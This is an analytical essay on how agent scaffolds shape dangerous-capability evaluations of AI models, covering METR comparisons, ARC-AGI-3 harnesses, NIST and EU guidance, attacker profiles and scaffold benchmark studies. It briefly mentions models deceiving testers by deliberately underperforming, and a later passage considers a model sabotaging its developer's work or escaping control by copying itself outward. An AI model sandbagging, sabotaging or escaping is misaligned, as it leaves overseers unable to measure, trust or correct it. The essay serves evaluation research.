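In April 2026, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, criticized METR's own use of general scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR had underestimated the state of the art since Claude Code and Codex appeared in May 2025, because it did not test models inside them. The post attributed much of the practical progress of 2025 to these products rather than to better models. It also noted that OpenAI had described GPT-5.3 as "optimized for agentic coding tasks in Codex or similar environments". The post accepted that METR might want to measure the models themselves, but asked why it couldn't also test them inside these products.

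The authors corrected the post after a commenter pointed out that METR had tried Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. A METR employee who writes as LawrenceC confirmed this in a comment and added that METR had previously tested other scaffolds from the literature. The post had also wrongly described Inspect, which UK AISI publishes, as METR's proprietary harness. One author still found METR's result very surprising, and a reader contrasted it with the large differences between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, another test of coding agents.

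LawrenceC's reply shows that METR had compared the products, but the comparison used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so it does not show that general scaffolds are good enough for newer models. The post focused more on Opus 4.6, and LawrenceC agreed that METR's tasks could no longer measure that model's time horizon accurately. When a model can already complete nearly all of the tasks in a set, the evaluator would struggle to detect any further gain from a better scaffold. METR's compromise is sensible, but it needs further tests on newer models and harder tasks.

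### Models trained inside another scaffold

A scaffold shared by every model may not suit them all equally well. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) made this complaint about ARC Prize's official harness. OpenAI found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also started deleting the oldest messages.

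OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in the conversation, and to continue from a summary when the conversation becomes too long. It deploys them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. When it restored both features, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra on private games point in the same direction.

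Testing two models in a common scaffold is a fair guide to how they compare at their best only if g, the gain each would make in its best scaffold, is about the same for both. If developers train each new model to fit their own scaffolds more closely, g will grow, and scores in an unchanged outside scaffold will understate progress by more each year. For dangerous capabilities, understating progress is worse than overstating it.

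It is unclear how far developers have trained models to work with their own products. OpenAI's account establishes this for the handling of reasoning and long conversations, but not for every feature of a product. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting the product to the model, which outsiders could not easily copy. They found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, but they present joint training as speculation and say that their analysis cannot demonstrate it. METR did not find a clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex, which suggests that any benefit from joint training is not always large.

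François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that every customer can use and that the provider did not develop for the test. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the tester clearly reports the settings and the cost.

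An evaluator can keep the tools, task instructions and budget the same while letting each model handle its memory as its developer intended. This is a better rule than requiring identical software. Some unfairness will remain, since one company's memory features may be better than another's, but customers and attackers get those features along with access to the model. The rule is harder to apply to open-weight models, because users can run them with any software.

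The Standard harness still has some use despite this objection. Astra leads Sol by 55 points on it, and by about 60 with OpenAI's context features switched on, although the second comparison mixes private games with public ones. In this case, changing the scaffold changed both scores far more than the gap between them. Evaluators cannot count on this, because in other tests changing the scaffold changed how the models ranked.

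### What official guidance recommends

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include government bodies from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026 to advise outside evaluators. The paper recommends that they always mark answers in a comparable way, with the same criteria and graders. It recommends that they decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn.

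The Network's reason is that a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. Evaluators should hold the prompt and settings constant to compare how well a particular prompt works across models, but to find out what a model is capable of, they should try to bring out its best performance. By that reasoning, a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability should allow adjustments for each model.

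The guidance does not extend this to scaffolds. It puts agent evaluations out of scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them too, and it lists scaffold design among the further problems that agent evaluations raise. For these problems it refers readers to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2 and the example protocol METR published with its 2024 guidelines.

NIST AI 800-2, released as a draft on 30 January 2026, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* says the draft's principles for test design include comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. External validity means that test conditions resemble those of real use, and performance optimisation is NIST's name for capability elicitation. Comparability and cost control favour one simple scaffold,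 performance optimisation favours searching for the scaffold that performs best, and external validity favours the scaffold that the relevant users would have. The draft also says that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". For a dangerous capability, a score from a common scaffold may fall well short of the worst case.

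## The case for matching the scaffold to the likely attacker

Someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to use the scaffold an evaluator chose. Evaluators who accept this aim for the attacker-matched score, which uses the best scaffold available to a specified attacker. They cannot tell from this point alone whether standard tests score models too low or too high, so it is not necessarily a reason to test harder.

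### An argument that supports opposite conclusions

A misuse test is meant to estimate what an attacker could achieve with a model. The first premise of the argument for matching is that this depends on the attacker as well as the model. NIST accepts this in its draft guidance on misuse, which attributes the risk partly to malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints. The second premise is that attackers will not use evaluators' scaffolds. If both premises hold, a score in a standard scaffold may be a poor estimate of what attackers could achieve.

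The final premise is doubtful. The ReAct loop is public, and anyone can get Claude Code or Codex, so an attacker may well choose the same software as an evaluator. Even an attacker who chooses different software may get similar results, as METR did when it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds.

Skilled attackers, though, might build a scaffold that works better than the standard tools. IAPS (2024), an AI policy think tank, urged NIST to recommend realistic simulations of adversaries who are well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated. Such adversaries could spend months adapting a scaffold to one kind of target. A test in a plain loop would then score the model too low, and the evaluator would have to build comparable tools.

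Most attackers may have nothing like these resources. If they lack the skill, money or time to search for a good scaffold, the score a team of specialists gets with the best scaffold it finds is too high for them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows for this view. It says that elicitation does not always have to aim for a model's upper limit, only for the level relevant to what the evaluator is measuring. In the earlier example, the model scored 30% in the common scaffold, 42% in the attacker's and 55% in the best one the evaluator found. The common scaffold understates what this attacker could do by 12 points, and the best one overstates it by 13.

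Even the plain loop may overstate what the least skilled attackers can do. The attacker-matched score assumes that attackers pick the best scaffold within their reach, but a novice who types questions into a chatbot has not done so.

Both conclusions can be right, since the same model may attract novices and experts. The evaluator has to decide which group's score matters, and the most common attacker is not always the right choice. Suppose 1,000 novices each attempt an attack with a 2% chance of success, and ten experts each attempt one with a 60% chance. On average, the novices succeed 20 times and the experts six times. If a successful expert attack does ten times as much damage as a novice's, the experts cause three quarters of the total damage, although they are about 1% of the attackers.

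The answer changes again if the evaluator counts only the damage that the model adds. If the experts would have succeeded half the time without the model, it gives them one extra success, which does as much damage as ten successful novice attacks. If the novices would all have failed without it, the model gives them 20 extra successes, and they account for two thirds of the added damage. These figures are invented, and a benchmark score is not the probability that a real attack succeeds. But the example shows that "the likely attacker" is too vague a target for a test.

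### How to specify an attacker

According to UK AISI, malicious actors differ in three ways that affect the test. Their elicitation skill determines which techniques they can apply, their knowledge of the field helps them write good prompts and recognise wrong answers, and their computing power limits their use of compute-intensive methods such as groups of agents.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, goes further and divides an attacker into six attributes. Each has four or five tiers, and Zhang suggests how each could shape an evaluation:

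| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts existing products | Invents new methods | How much elicitation the evaluator does |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Mastery | Which steps the evaluator supplies as hints |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a few | 100 or more people | Number of sessions and division of labour |
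| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Large, lasting facilities | Software and equipment, including the scaffold |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | How much the evaluator spends |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | How long participants have, including time to learn the set-up |

The middle tiers of technical sophistication matter most for the choice of scaffold. An "Intermediate" attacker can run a model on their own machines. An "Advanced" one can build software around it that gives it tools and memory and carries out multi-step tasks. An "Expert" can also change the weights. These tiers describe what attackers can build themselves, but even someone in the lowest tier can install someone else's scaffold, so the evaluator also has to check which scaffolds are available to download.

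The labels are easy to misapply. Zhang's example of a cyber attacker is a group of five criminals with $50,000 to $1 million to spend and a time horizon of a day to a week. The profile places them in the Advanced tier, but the description says they have "intermediate technical fluency". An evaluator who followed the profile would assume the group could build a scaffold, while one who followed the description might assume it would use an off-the-shelf one. It would be safer to write down what the attacker can do, for example "can adapt a public scaffold but cannot fine-tune a model", than to rely on a label.

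The attacker's domain knowledge affects the choice of tasks as well as tools. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) considers software developers who attack from inside an organisation. They can already program and know the basic infrastructure, so a test of general programming would reveal little about the danger. The evaluator should test whether the model makes them better at cyberattacks. Zhang would similarly give the model hints for steps that the attacker could complete without help, so that the model does not fail the whole task at one of those steps.

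An attacker's budget limits how many attempts they can make. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 2%, this is about 10% after five attempts and 87% after 100. Zhang asks which of these numbers of attempts better reflects what an attacker can afford, and notes that many companies' policies leave the question open. At $50 an attempt, 100 attempts would cost $5,000, which is within the $10,000 budget that RAND, a research organisation, assumed for a lone professional in its work on the theft of model weights. The formula overstates the attacker's chances if attempts tend to fail for the same reason, or if a failed attack alerts the victim.

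Access also makes a large difference. People who have a model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals and run it in any scaffold, and the developer cannot see what they do. People who use the developer's service have to get past its safeguards, and the developer can monitor them, tighten the filters or close their accounts. But the service may include features that help them, such as the context features behind GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators should therefore not assume that access through the service means a weaker scaffold.

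Few developers describe their attackers in this much detail. Zhang compared twelve companies' safety policies as they stood in April 2026. The most specific description was of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, in a 2024 policy by Magic, a developer of coding models. Other policies used terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for the risks Zhang examined.

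Under Microsoft's policy, testers should extrapolate from the resources they use for elicitation to those available to the actors in each threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave this approach 75% for linking elicitation to attackers' efforts, and asked for more detail on those resources. Until Microsoft provides that detail, outsiders cannot check whether a given scaffold was good enough.

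### Bounding adversaries

An evaluator can use a test team that differs from the likely attackers, as long as it is at least as dangerous as they are. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends using such a team, called a "bounding adversary". Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse the model, and each is likely to be more skilled. If the contractors cannot get a dangerous result, the terrorists probably can't either.

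The evaluator therefore does not need to know which scaffold a terrorist would use, only that the team will find one at least as good for this model. Redwood Research says this judgement depends on comparing the team's labour and skill with the attacker's, which an evaluator can do roughly. Even a larger and more skilled team may miss an idea that occurs to a single attacker, so the bound is only probable.

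A bounding adversary is more useful for ruling out a danger than for establishing one. If the team fails, weaker attackers will probably fail too, but if it succeeds, they may still fail. The evaluator can therefore add a test in a plain loop, as a rough minimum for anyone able to install simple software. In the running example, this gives a range from 30% to 55%. If the threshold were 60% or 25%, both scores would fall on the same side of it, and the evaluator could reach a verdict without describing the attacker any further. At the actual threshold of 50%, the verdict depends on the attacker, so the more detailed work of the previous section becomes worthwhile.

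Matching the scaffold to the likely attacker works only if evaluators can identify a group of attackers and put an upper limit on its abilities. This is hard when a model's weights are public, because anyone in the machine learning research community can work on it, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble a team to match that entire community. If the attackers include well-funded states, even a large evaluation team may be less capable than they are. An evaluator who hires ever stronger teams to cover such cases ends up searching for the best scaffold, with the same costs and remaining uncertainty as that approach.

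### The EU Code of Practice

Since July 2025, a European code has asked developers to match attackers' elicitation in their evaluations. The European Commission (2025), in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter. Companies can also comply in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

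The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, defines "model elicitation" as technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities and propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways). The purpose is to accurately measure the full range of both "that can likely be attained". "Full range" favours an extensive search, but "likely" excludes results that nobody is expected to reach.

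Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating the model and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly. It lists scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompts and test-time compute as things a developer might adapt. Signatories must also at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario and the context in which people are expected to use the model, for example by providing equivalent scaffolding or tools. The expected context includes products that the developer plans or is considering, as well as known uses of similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar uses of its own model.

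The words "at least" settle much of the dispute described above. A company that expects only unskilled attackers must still meet the state-of-the-art requirement, so it cannot use those attackers to justify weak elicitation. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. Matching the scaffold to the likely attacker can therefore make the test more demanding but not less. A company may use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk, but a model's failure in a plain loop will rarely be conclusive.

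A single test may not meet both matching demands. Suppose a developer plans to sell its model inside a coding product that asks the user's permission before each risky command. A criminal would want a scaffold that never asks and that has tools for scanning networks. A test in the product could underestimate what the criminal can do, and a test in the criminal's scaffold would not show how the model behaves for ordinary customers. But the Code does not require a single test, so the developer can run both and base each conclusion on the relevant one. For a misuse threshold, the developer should use the higher score if the criminal could also use the product.

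The two demands still compete for resources. The European Commission's text gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and a team preparing two scaffolds will have less time to improve each. Combining the results into one headline figure would also hide which demand the figure was meant to meet.

The safety chapter leaves developers to describe misuse actors themselves, although its glossary describes one type of attacker precisely. It defines "non-state external threats" as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. If the elicitation rules used this definition, outsiders could more easily judge whether a developer had matched the scaffold to the right attacker.

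Published reports so far give little basis for such a judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers had reported about one model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some elicitation methods, but the comparison found no mention of any from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI reported 12 in some of its own. The comparison does not link these numbers to any attacker's budget. Developers may also have done elicitation without reporting it, and some of the models, such as DeepSeek's R1, came out before the Code.

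### Shared tools, later tools and unknown attackers

One objection to matching is that an unskilled attacker doesn't have to build a scaffold, because a single skilled person can publish one for thousands of others to use. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) lists research systems for security and coding tasks that range from light wrappers around a simple loop to combinations of several models, many tools and human feedback. If a strong scaffold is free to download, it belongs in the set A of every attacker who can install it. The attacker's own skill then limits only the private improvements they could add.

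Redwood Research relies on the same process in its defence of bounding adversaries. It argues that when the open-source community publishes a better scaffold, the test team can use it as soon as terrorists can, and so stays ahead. It gives no example of a scaffold spreading from skilled attackers to unskilled ones. Builders may have good reasons to keep their tools private, since publishing the tools would help defenders recognise them. Even after publication, a user may lack the money for long runs or the knowledge to see that the agent has gone wrong.

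Still, the objection should change how an evaluator matches an unskilled attacker. The evaluator should use the best scaffold in circulation that this person could operate, even if they could not have written it. A test could approximate this by having specialists choose and install a public scaffold, then giving it only the instructions and budget a novice would provide. The result would be close to the best-scaffold score if the best tools are public, and lower if experts can build much better ones in private.

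The attacker's options also grow after the evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute lists new agent frameworks among the outside developments that may let users draw new capabilities out of a model. If old tools stay available, A can only grow for an open-weight model, so the attacker-matched score, which is a maximum over A, can rise but not fall. A score matched to an attacker in October 2026 is therefore a minimum for the same attacker a year later, and the specification should include a date.

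Like defenders of the search, Redwood Research would rerun the evaluation periodically as scaffolds and training methods improve. The European Commission's Code also requires developers to keep assessing a model throughout its life, but it exempts the lighter interim tests it prescribes from Appendix 3, including the duty to match attackers. An interim test that uses an old scaffold could therefore miss the improvement that made retesting necessary. Retesting comes too late for developers who release weights, so they have to forecast future tools instead.

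The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows attackers' abilities well. Zhang bases the financial tiers partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Yet the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million, in 2026 dollars, on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. An evaluator who matched the scaffold to the typical plot would have missed Aum Shinrikyo's programme. Zhang calls the highest financial tier preliminary because there are few cases.

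The evidence on time is no better. Of 1,360 terrorism cases in an American dataset, only 272 had usable timing information. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses figures from the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before detection. That figure leaves out the preparation before the break-in, which is when an attacker would build a scaffold. These records also contain only discovered attacks, and the most capable attackers may be the least likely to appear in them. Documented attacks that used AI can help, but they have the same bias.

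This uncertainty lets developers choose a convenient attacker. A company whose model scores 55% in a strong scaffold and 42% in a weaker one could decide afterwards that only attackers with the weaker scaffold were realistic. Zhang proposes that developers commit to an attacker profile before they test, as medical researchers register a trial before they collect data, and that an outside body check whether the evaluation followed it. Committing in advance would stop a company from changing the attacker to suit the result, but not from choosing a weak one at the start. Evaluators can also test against a range of attackers and report which assumptions would change the verdict.

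Poor knowledge of attackers affects the other approaches too. A common scaffold suits some attackers and not others, whether or not the evaluator says which. Searching for the best scaffold means assuming that someone dangerous could match the evaluator's effort. Specifying the attacker at least lets others see and dispute the assumption.

### Risks without an attacker

Some of the most serious risks do not involve misuse. If a laboratory uses a model to automate its own AI research, progress could become too fast for people to oversee, even if everyone involved has good intentions. There is no attacker to match in this case, so the relevant scaffold is the one that the laboratory's own researchers use or could soon build.

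That scaffold may be very different from anything the public can download. It might give the agent access to the company's code, its records of past experiments and large numbers of chips. An outside evaluator who tests the model in a plain loop on one machine could badly underestimate how much research it can do inside the company. The developer has to either share its scaffold with the evaluator or run the test itself and let the evaluator inspect the work. METR's use of information from companies about their internal agents is a partial substitute.

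The Code covers this situation indirectly. The European Commission's text lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and its definition of "use" includes use by the developer. Together with Appendix 3.2, this means the expected context of use can be the developer's own research operation, so the test should use scaffolding equivalent to that operation's. The requirement to match misuse actors adds nothing here because the scenario involves no misuse actors.

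The same reasoning applies to a model that might sabotage its developer's work or escape its control. What the model could do depends on the tools and permissions the developer has given it, so the evaluator should begin with the scaffold in which it actually runs. If the model can write software, it may be able to build itself a better scaffold, so this test shows only the minimum it could do. A model that copied itself to outside machines would no longer have the developer's scaffold, and the evaluator would have to test what it could assemble from public tools. If a person stole the weights to automate AI research, the evaluator would need to specify an attacker with enough computing power to run the experiments.

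## How far scaffold choice moves scores on general agent tasks

By different estimates, changing a model's scaffold can have no detectable effect on its score or move it by almost 50 percentage points. These estimates come from ordinary tasks, such as repairing software, answering questions with the help of the web and preparing financial documents, so they bear on dangerous capabilities only indirectly. They still matter to an evaluator choosing a scaffold, because a low score from a competent plain loop is weak evidence that a model is safe if the loop can fall 30 points short of the model's best score. If the loop already comes close to that best score, searching for a better scaffold adds little.

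### Measurements from 2023 and 2024

In March 2024, METR tried to measure how much OpenAI's training had improved GPT-4 and how much an outside team could add with a better scaffold. It gathered 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families, including programming, server repairs, web research and estimation, and allowed 500,000 tokens per attempt. The base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold with a command line and Python. The June 2023 version solved 30% in nearly the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and had the model propose eight actions at every step, with the best one chosen by a copy of the model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings. Together, these changes raised the score to 38%.

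The last 8 points, which include the effect of fine-tuning that copy, were not statistically significant. OpenAI's training raised scores about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. Both comparisons have weaknesses. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It also included some task families only after a similar agent had succeeded on a few of them, which could exaggerate the differences between agents.

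Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the LangChain library, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. Like ReAct, the basic scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and action, so two similar loops can give quite different scores.

Davidson and others (2023) measured gains in a different unit, the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Gundlach and colleagues report that, in that study, some techniques matched the gain from 10 to 100 times as much compute, and one agent scaffold, LATS, matched the gain from about ten times as much. Readers can use this unit to compare a scaffold with a bigger model, but they can't convert it directly into test points, because a tenfold increase in compute may add 3 points to one score and 30 to another. Both studies also predate today's reasoning models and coding products.

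### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR's comparison from February 2026 is closer to the choice evaluators face now. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its time-horizon tasks, then compared the results with its existing ones for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on luck. The analyst draws a new set of results at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, recalculates both time horizons, and repeats this many times. The percentages are the shares of these redrawn samples in which the product had the longer horizon. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of samples, so the two were about even. Triframe had a longer horizon than Codex in about 85% of samples, which favours Triframe but is well short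 of the 97.5% that a conventional two-sided test would require.

Neither percentage measures the size of the difference between scaffolds or shows that it is zero. Time-horizon estimates are imprecise, as the wide range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage for one scaffold. But earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements either.

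The products might have needed more tokens than the general scaffolds. To check, METR plotted each agent's results at smaller token budgets, counting every unfinished attempt as a failure. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with a limit of 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

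The choice of baselines also affects what the comparison means. Each product was compared with the general scaffold that seemed to suit its model better, as METR had preliminary signs that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Claude Code might have looked better against Triframe, and Codex against ReAct. The result supports using well-made general scaffolds, but an evaluator who used only one of them for both models might still have underestimated one of the models.

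The transcripts suggest why the products did not do better. GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that prompts against giving up early could help moderately. It also thinks GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would matter to an evaluator whose result was close to a threshold.

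### Larger gaps on GAIA

Starace found much larger differences on GAIA, the test of general-assistant tasks. The study gave 139 questions to five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question, and followed a plan that Starace had registered before collecting the data. These are the percentages of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, counting attempts that ended in a software error as wrong:

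| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 |

The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 excludes attempts spoiled by a software error, all in the two scaffolds with planners. Excluding them is reasonable because the error came from Anthropic's service, not the scaffolds' design. But the error affected attempts in which compaction had removed earlier web addresses, and these attempts were presumably long. If long attempts tended to be on harder questions, excluding them makes the scaffolds with planners look better than they were. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

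Much of that gap may come from ReAct having different tools. The two scaffolds with planners had identical tools, and scores between them differed by only 4 points each for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but by 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for Haiku 4.5. Scaffold design clearly mattered for some models, but the 28-point gap may overstate the value of planning.

Starace also switched off extended reasoning for every model, partly to control costs. A separate planner may help less when a model already plans in its private reasoning, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller at the settings evaluators normally use.

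The registered prediction was that stronger models would vary less between scaffolds. This held on the easier questions when spoiled attempts were left out, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. However, Opus 4.7 already answered 83% of the easier questions correctly in ReAct, which left other scaffolds less room to improve on it. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26 points for Haiku 4.5, 22 for Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for Opus 4.7, so the strongest model varied most. A statistical test across all the questions confirmed that scaffolds affected the models differently, but not in the predicted direction.

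### Similar scores at very different costs

Other comparisons found small differences in scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in the open-source scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each model attempted each task once in each scaffold. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The 95% confidence interval for that 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points.

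The scaffolds differed more on some kinds of task than they did overall. When the agents had to write new software, OpenHands succeeded in 69% of attempts and the other two scaffolds in 38%, but each scaffold had only 16 attempts. For four of the six combinations, the paper's breakdown of failures gives one or two fewer solved tasks than its pass rates imply. By those lower counts, the largest gap is 10 points.

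OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though the agents took a similar number of turns. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may explain part of this gap, and a rough calculation suggests that part could be large. For Qwen, Goose's reported total works out to about 750 tokens per turn, including everything the model read. That is very little if each call resends the instructions and the whole transcript so far, so Goose's figure may omit text that OpenCode's includes.

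*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in the same three scaffolds on 100 investment-banking tasks, such as building a financial model or a client presentation. Human bankers took an average of five hours per task. An automated grader checked the results against lists of criteria, usually more than 100 long, and gave partial credit. Over three runs, Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 across the three scaffolds, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7.

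Time and cost again varied more than quality. With GPT-5.2, OpenHands took an average of 1,771 seconds per task and cost $2.32, while OpenCode took 977 seconds, cost $1.10 and scored slightly higher. Lau and colleagues found OpenCode faster than Goose with both models, which is hard to reconcile with the report that OpenCode used forty times as many tokens. Running time is not the same as token use, and they had no cost data for Goose, but this is another reason to treat the fortyfold figure with caution.

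Even a much smaller difference in token use would matter if each scaffold had the same token budget, because a limit that is more than enough for one scaffold could cut off many attempts in another.

### Leaderboards and reordered rankings

Gundlach and colleagues examined 18 models on the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents. For most of its tests, the leaderboard includes both a general scaffold and a specialist one built for that test. The specialist scaffolds usually raised accuracy, though some did so only by using far more tokens. In the best cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. In a regression that controlled for the test and the price of the run, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did.

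These results depend heavily on the general scaffold used as the baseline, in which the model performs every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a weaker baseline would have made the alternatives look even better, and they warn that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their tests. Claude Opus did the data analysis under their guidance, and they call the work a first pass.

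Changing the scaffold often changed the order of the models too. The analysis measures this with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order when the scaffold changes minus the share that swap. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. On GAIA, τ was 0.17 between the general scaffold and a specialist one, which means about 58% of model pairs kept their order. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the correlation between a specialist scaffold and Claude Code was negative. Rankings on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, stayed largely the same.

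These reversals come from interaction between model and scaffold, which means that the same change of scaffold helps one model more than another. For models m₁ and m₂ and scaffolds h₁ and h₂, the interaction is

I = [S(m₂, h₂) − S(m₂, h₁)] − [S(m₁, h₂) − S(m₁, h₁)].

If m₁ leads by L points in h₁, the two models swap places in h₂ whenever I is greater than L. A small interaction can therefore reorder models with similar scores, as can random variation between runs. A low τ can mean that scaffolds have strong effects, or only that the models had similar scores.

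Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software faults and hidden tests check the repair. The middle scaffold added context compression and retries of failed tool calls to the minimal one. The fullest also checked every step and could return to an earlier state. From the minimal to the fullest scaffold, GLM-5.1's score rose 13 points, from 52.5% to 65.5%, and the other two models' scores rose 8.5 points each. Within any one scaffold, the three models' scores were at most 5 points apart.

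Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. Their design favoured that conclusion, because they picked models with similar scores and included a deliberately bare scaffold. Their results on how the scaffold's effect varies by model are more informative. Moving from the middle scaffold to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score by 9 points but Kimi K2.6's by only 1.5. In six of nine comparisons, two models changed order between scaffolds, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved attempt out of 200.

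Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict, but the ranking of the agents stayed stable. Evaluators who compare models in a common scaffold can have some confidence in large leads, but small ones are worth checking in a second scaffold.

### Why the results disagree

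Claude Code did better than other scaffolds in some comparisons and worse in others. METR could not distinguish its performance from ReAct's with Opus 4.5. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% in Claude Code and 45.9% in a standardised scaffold, according to leaderboard figures that Zhang and colleagues cite. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another test of command-line work, Guo and colleagues found Claude Code to be the weakest scaffold for Opus 4.6, scoring 58.0% against 76.4% for the best.

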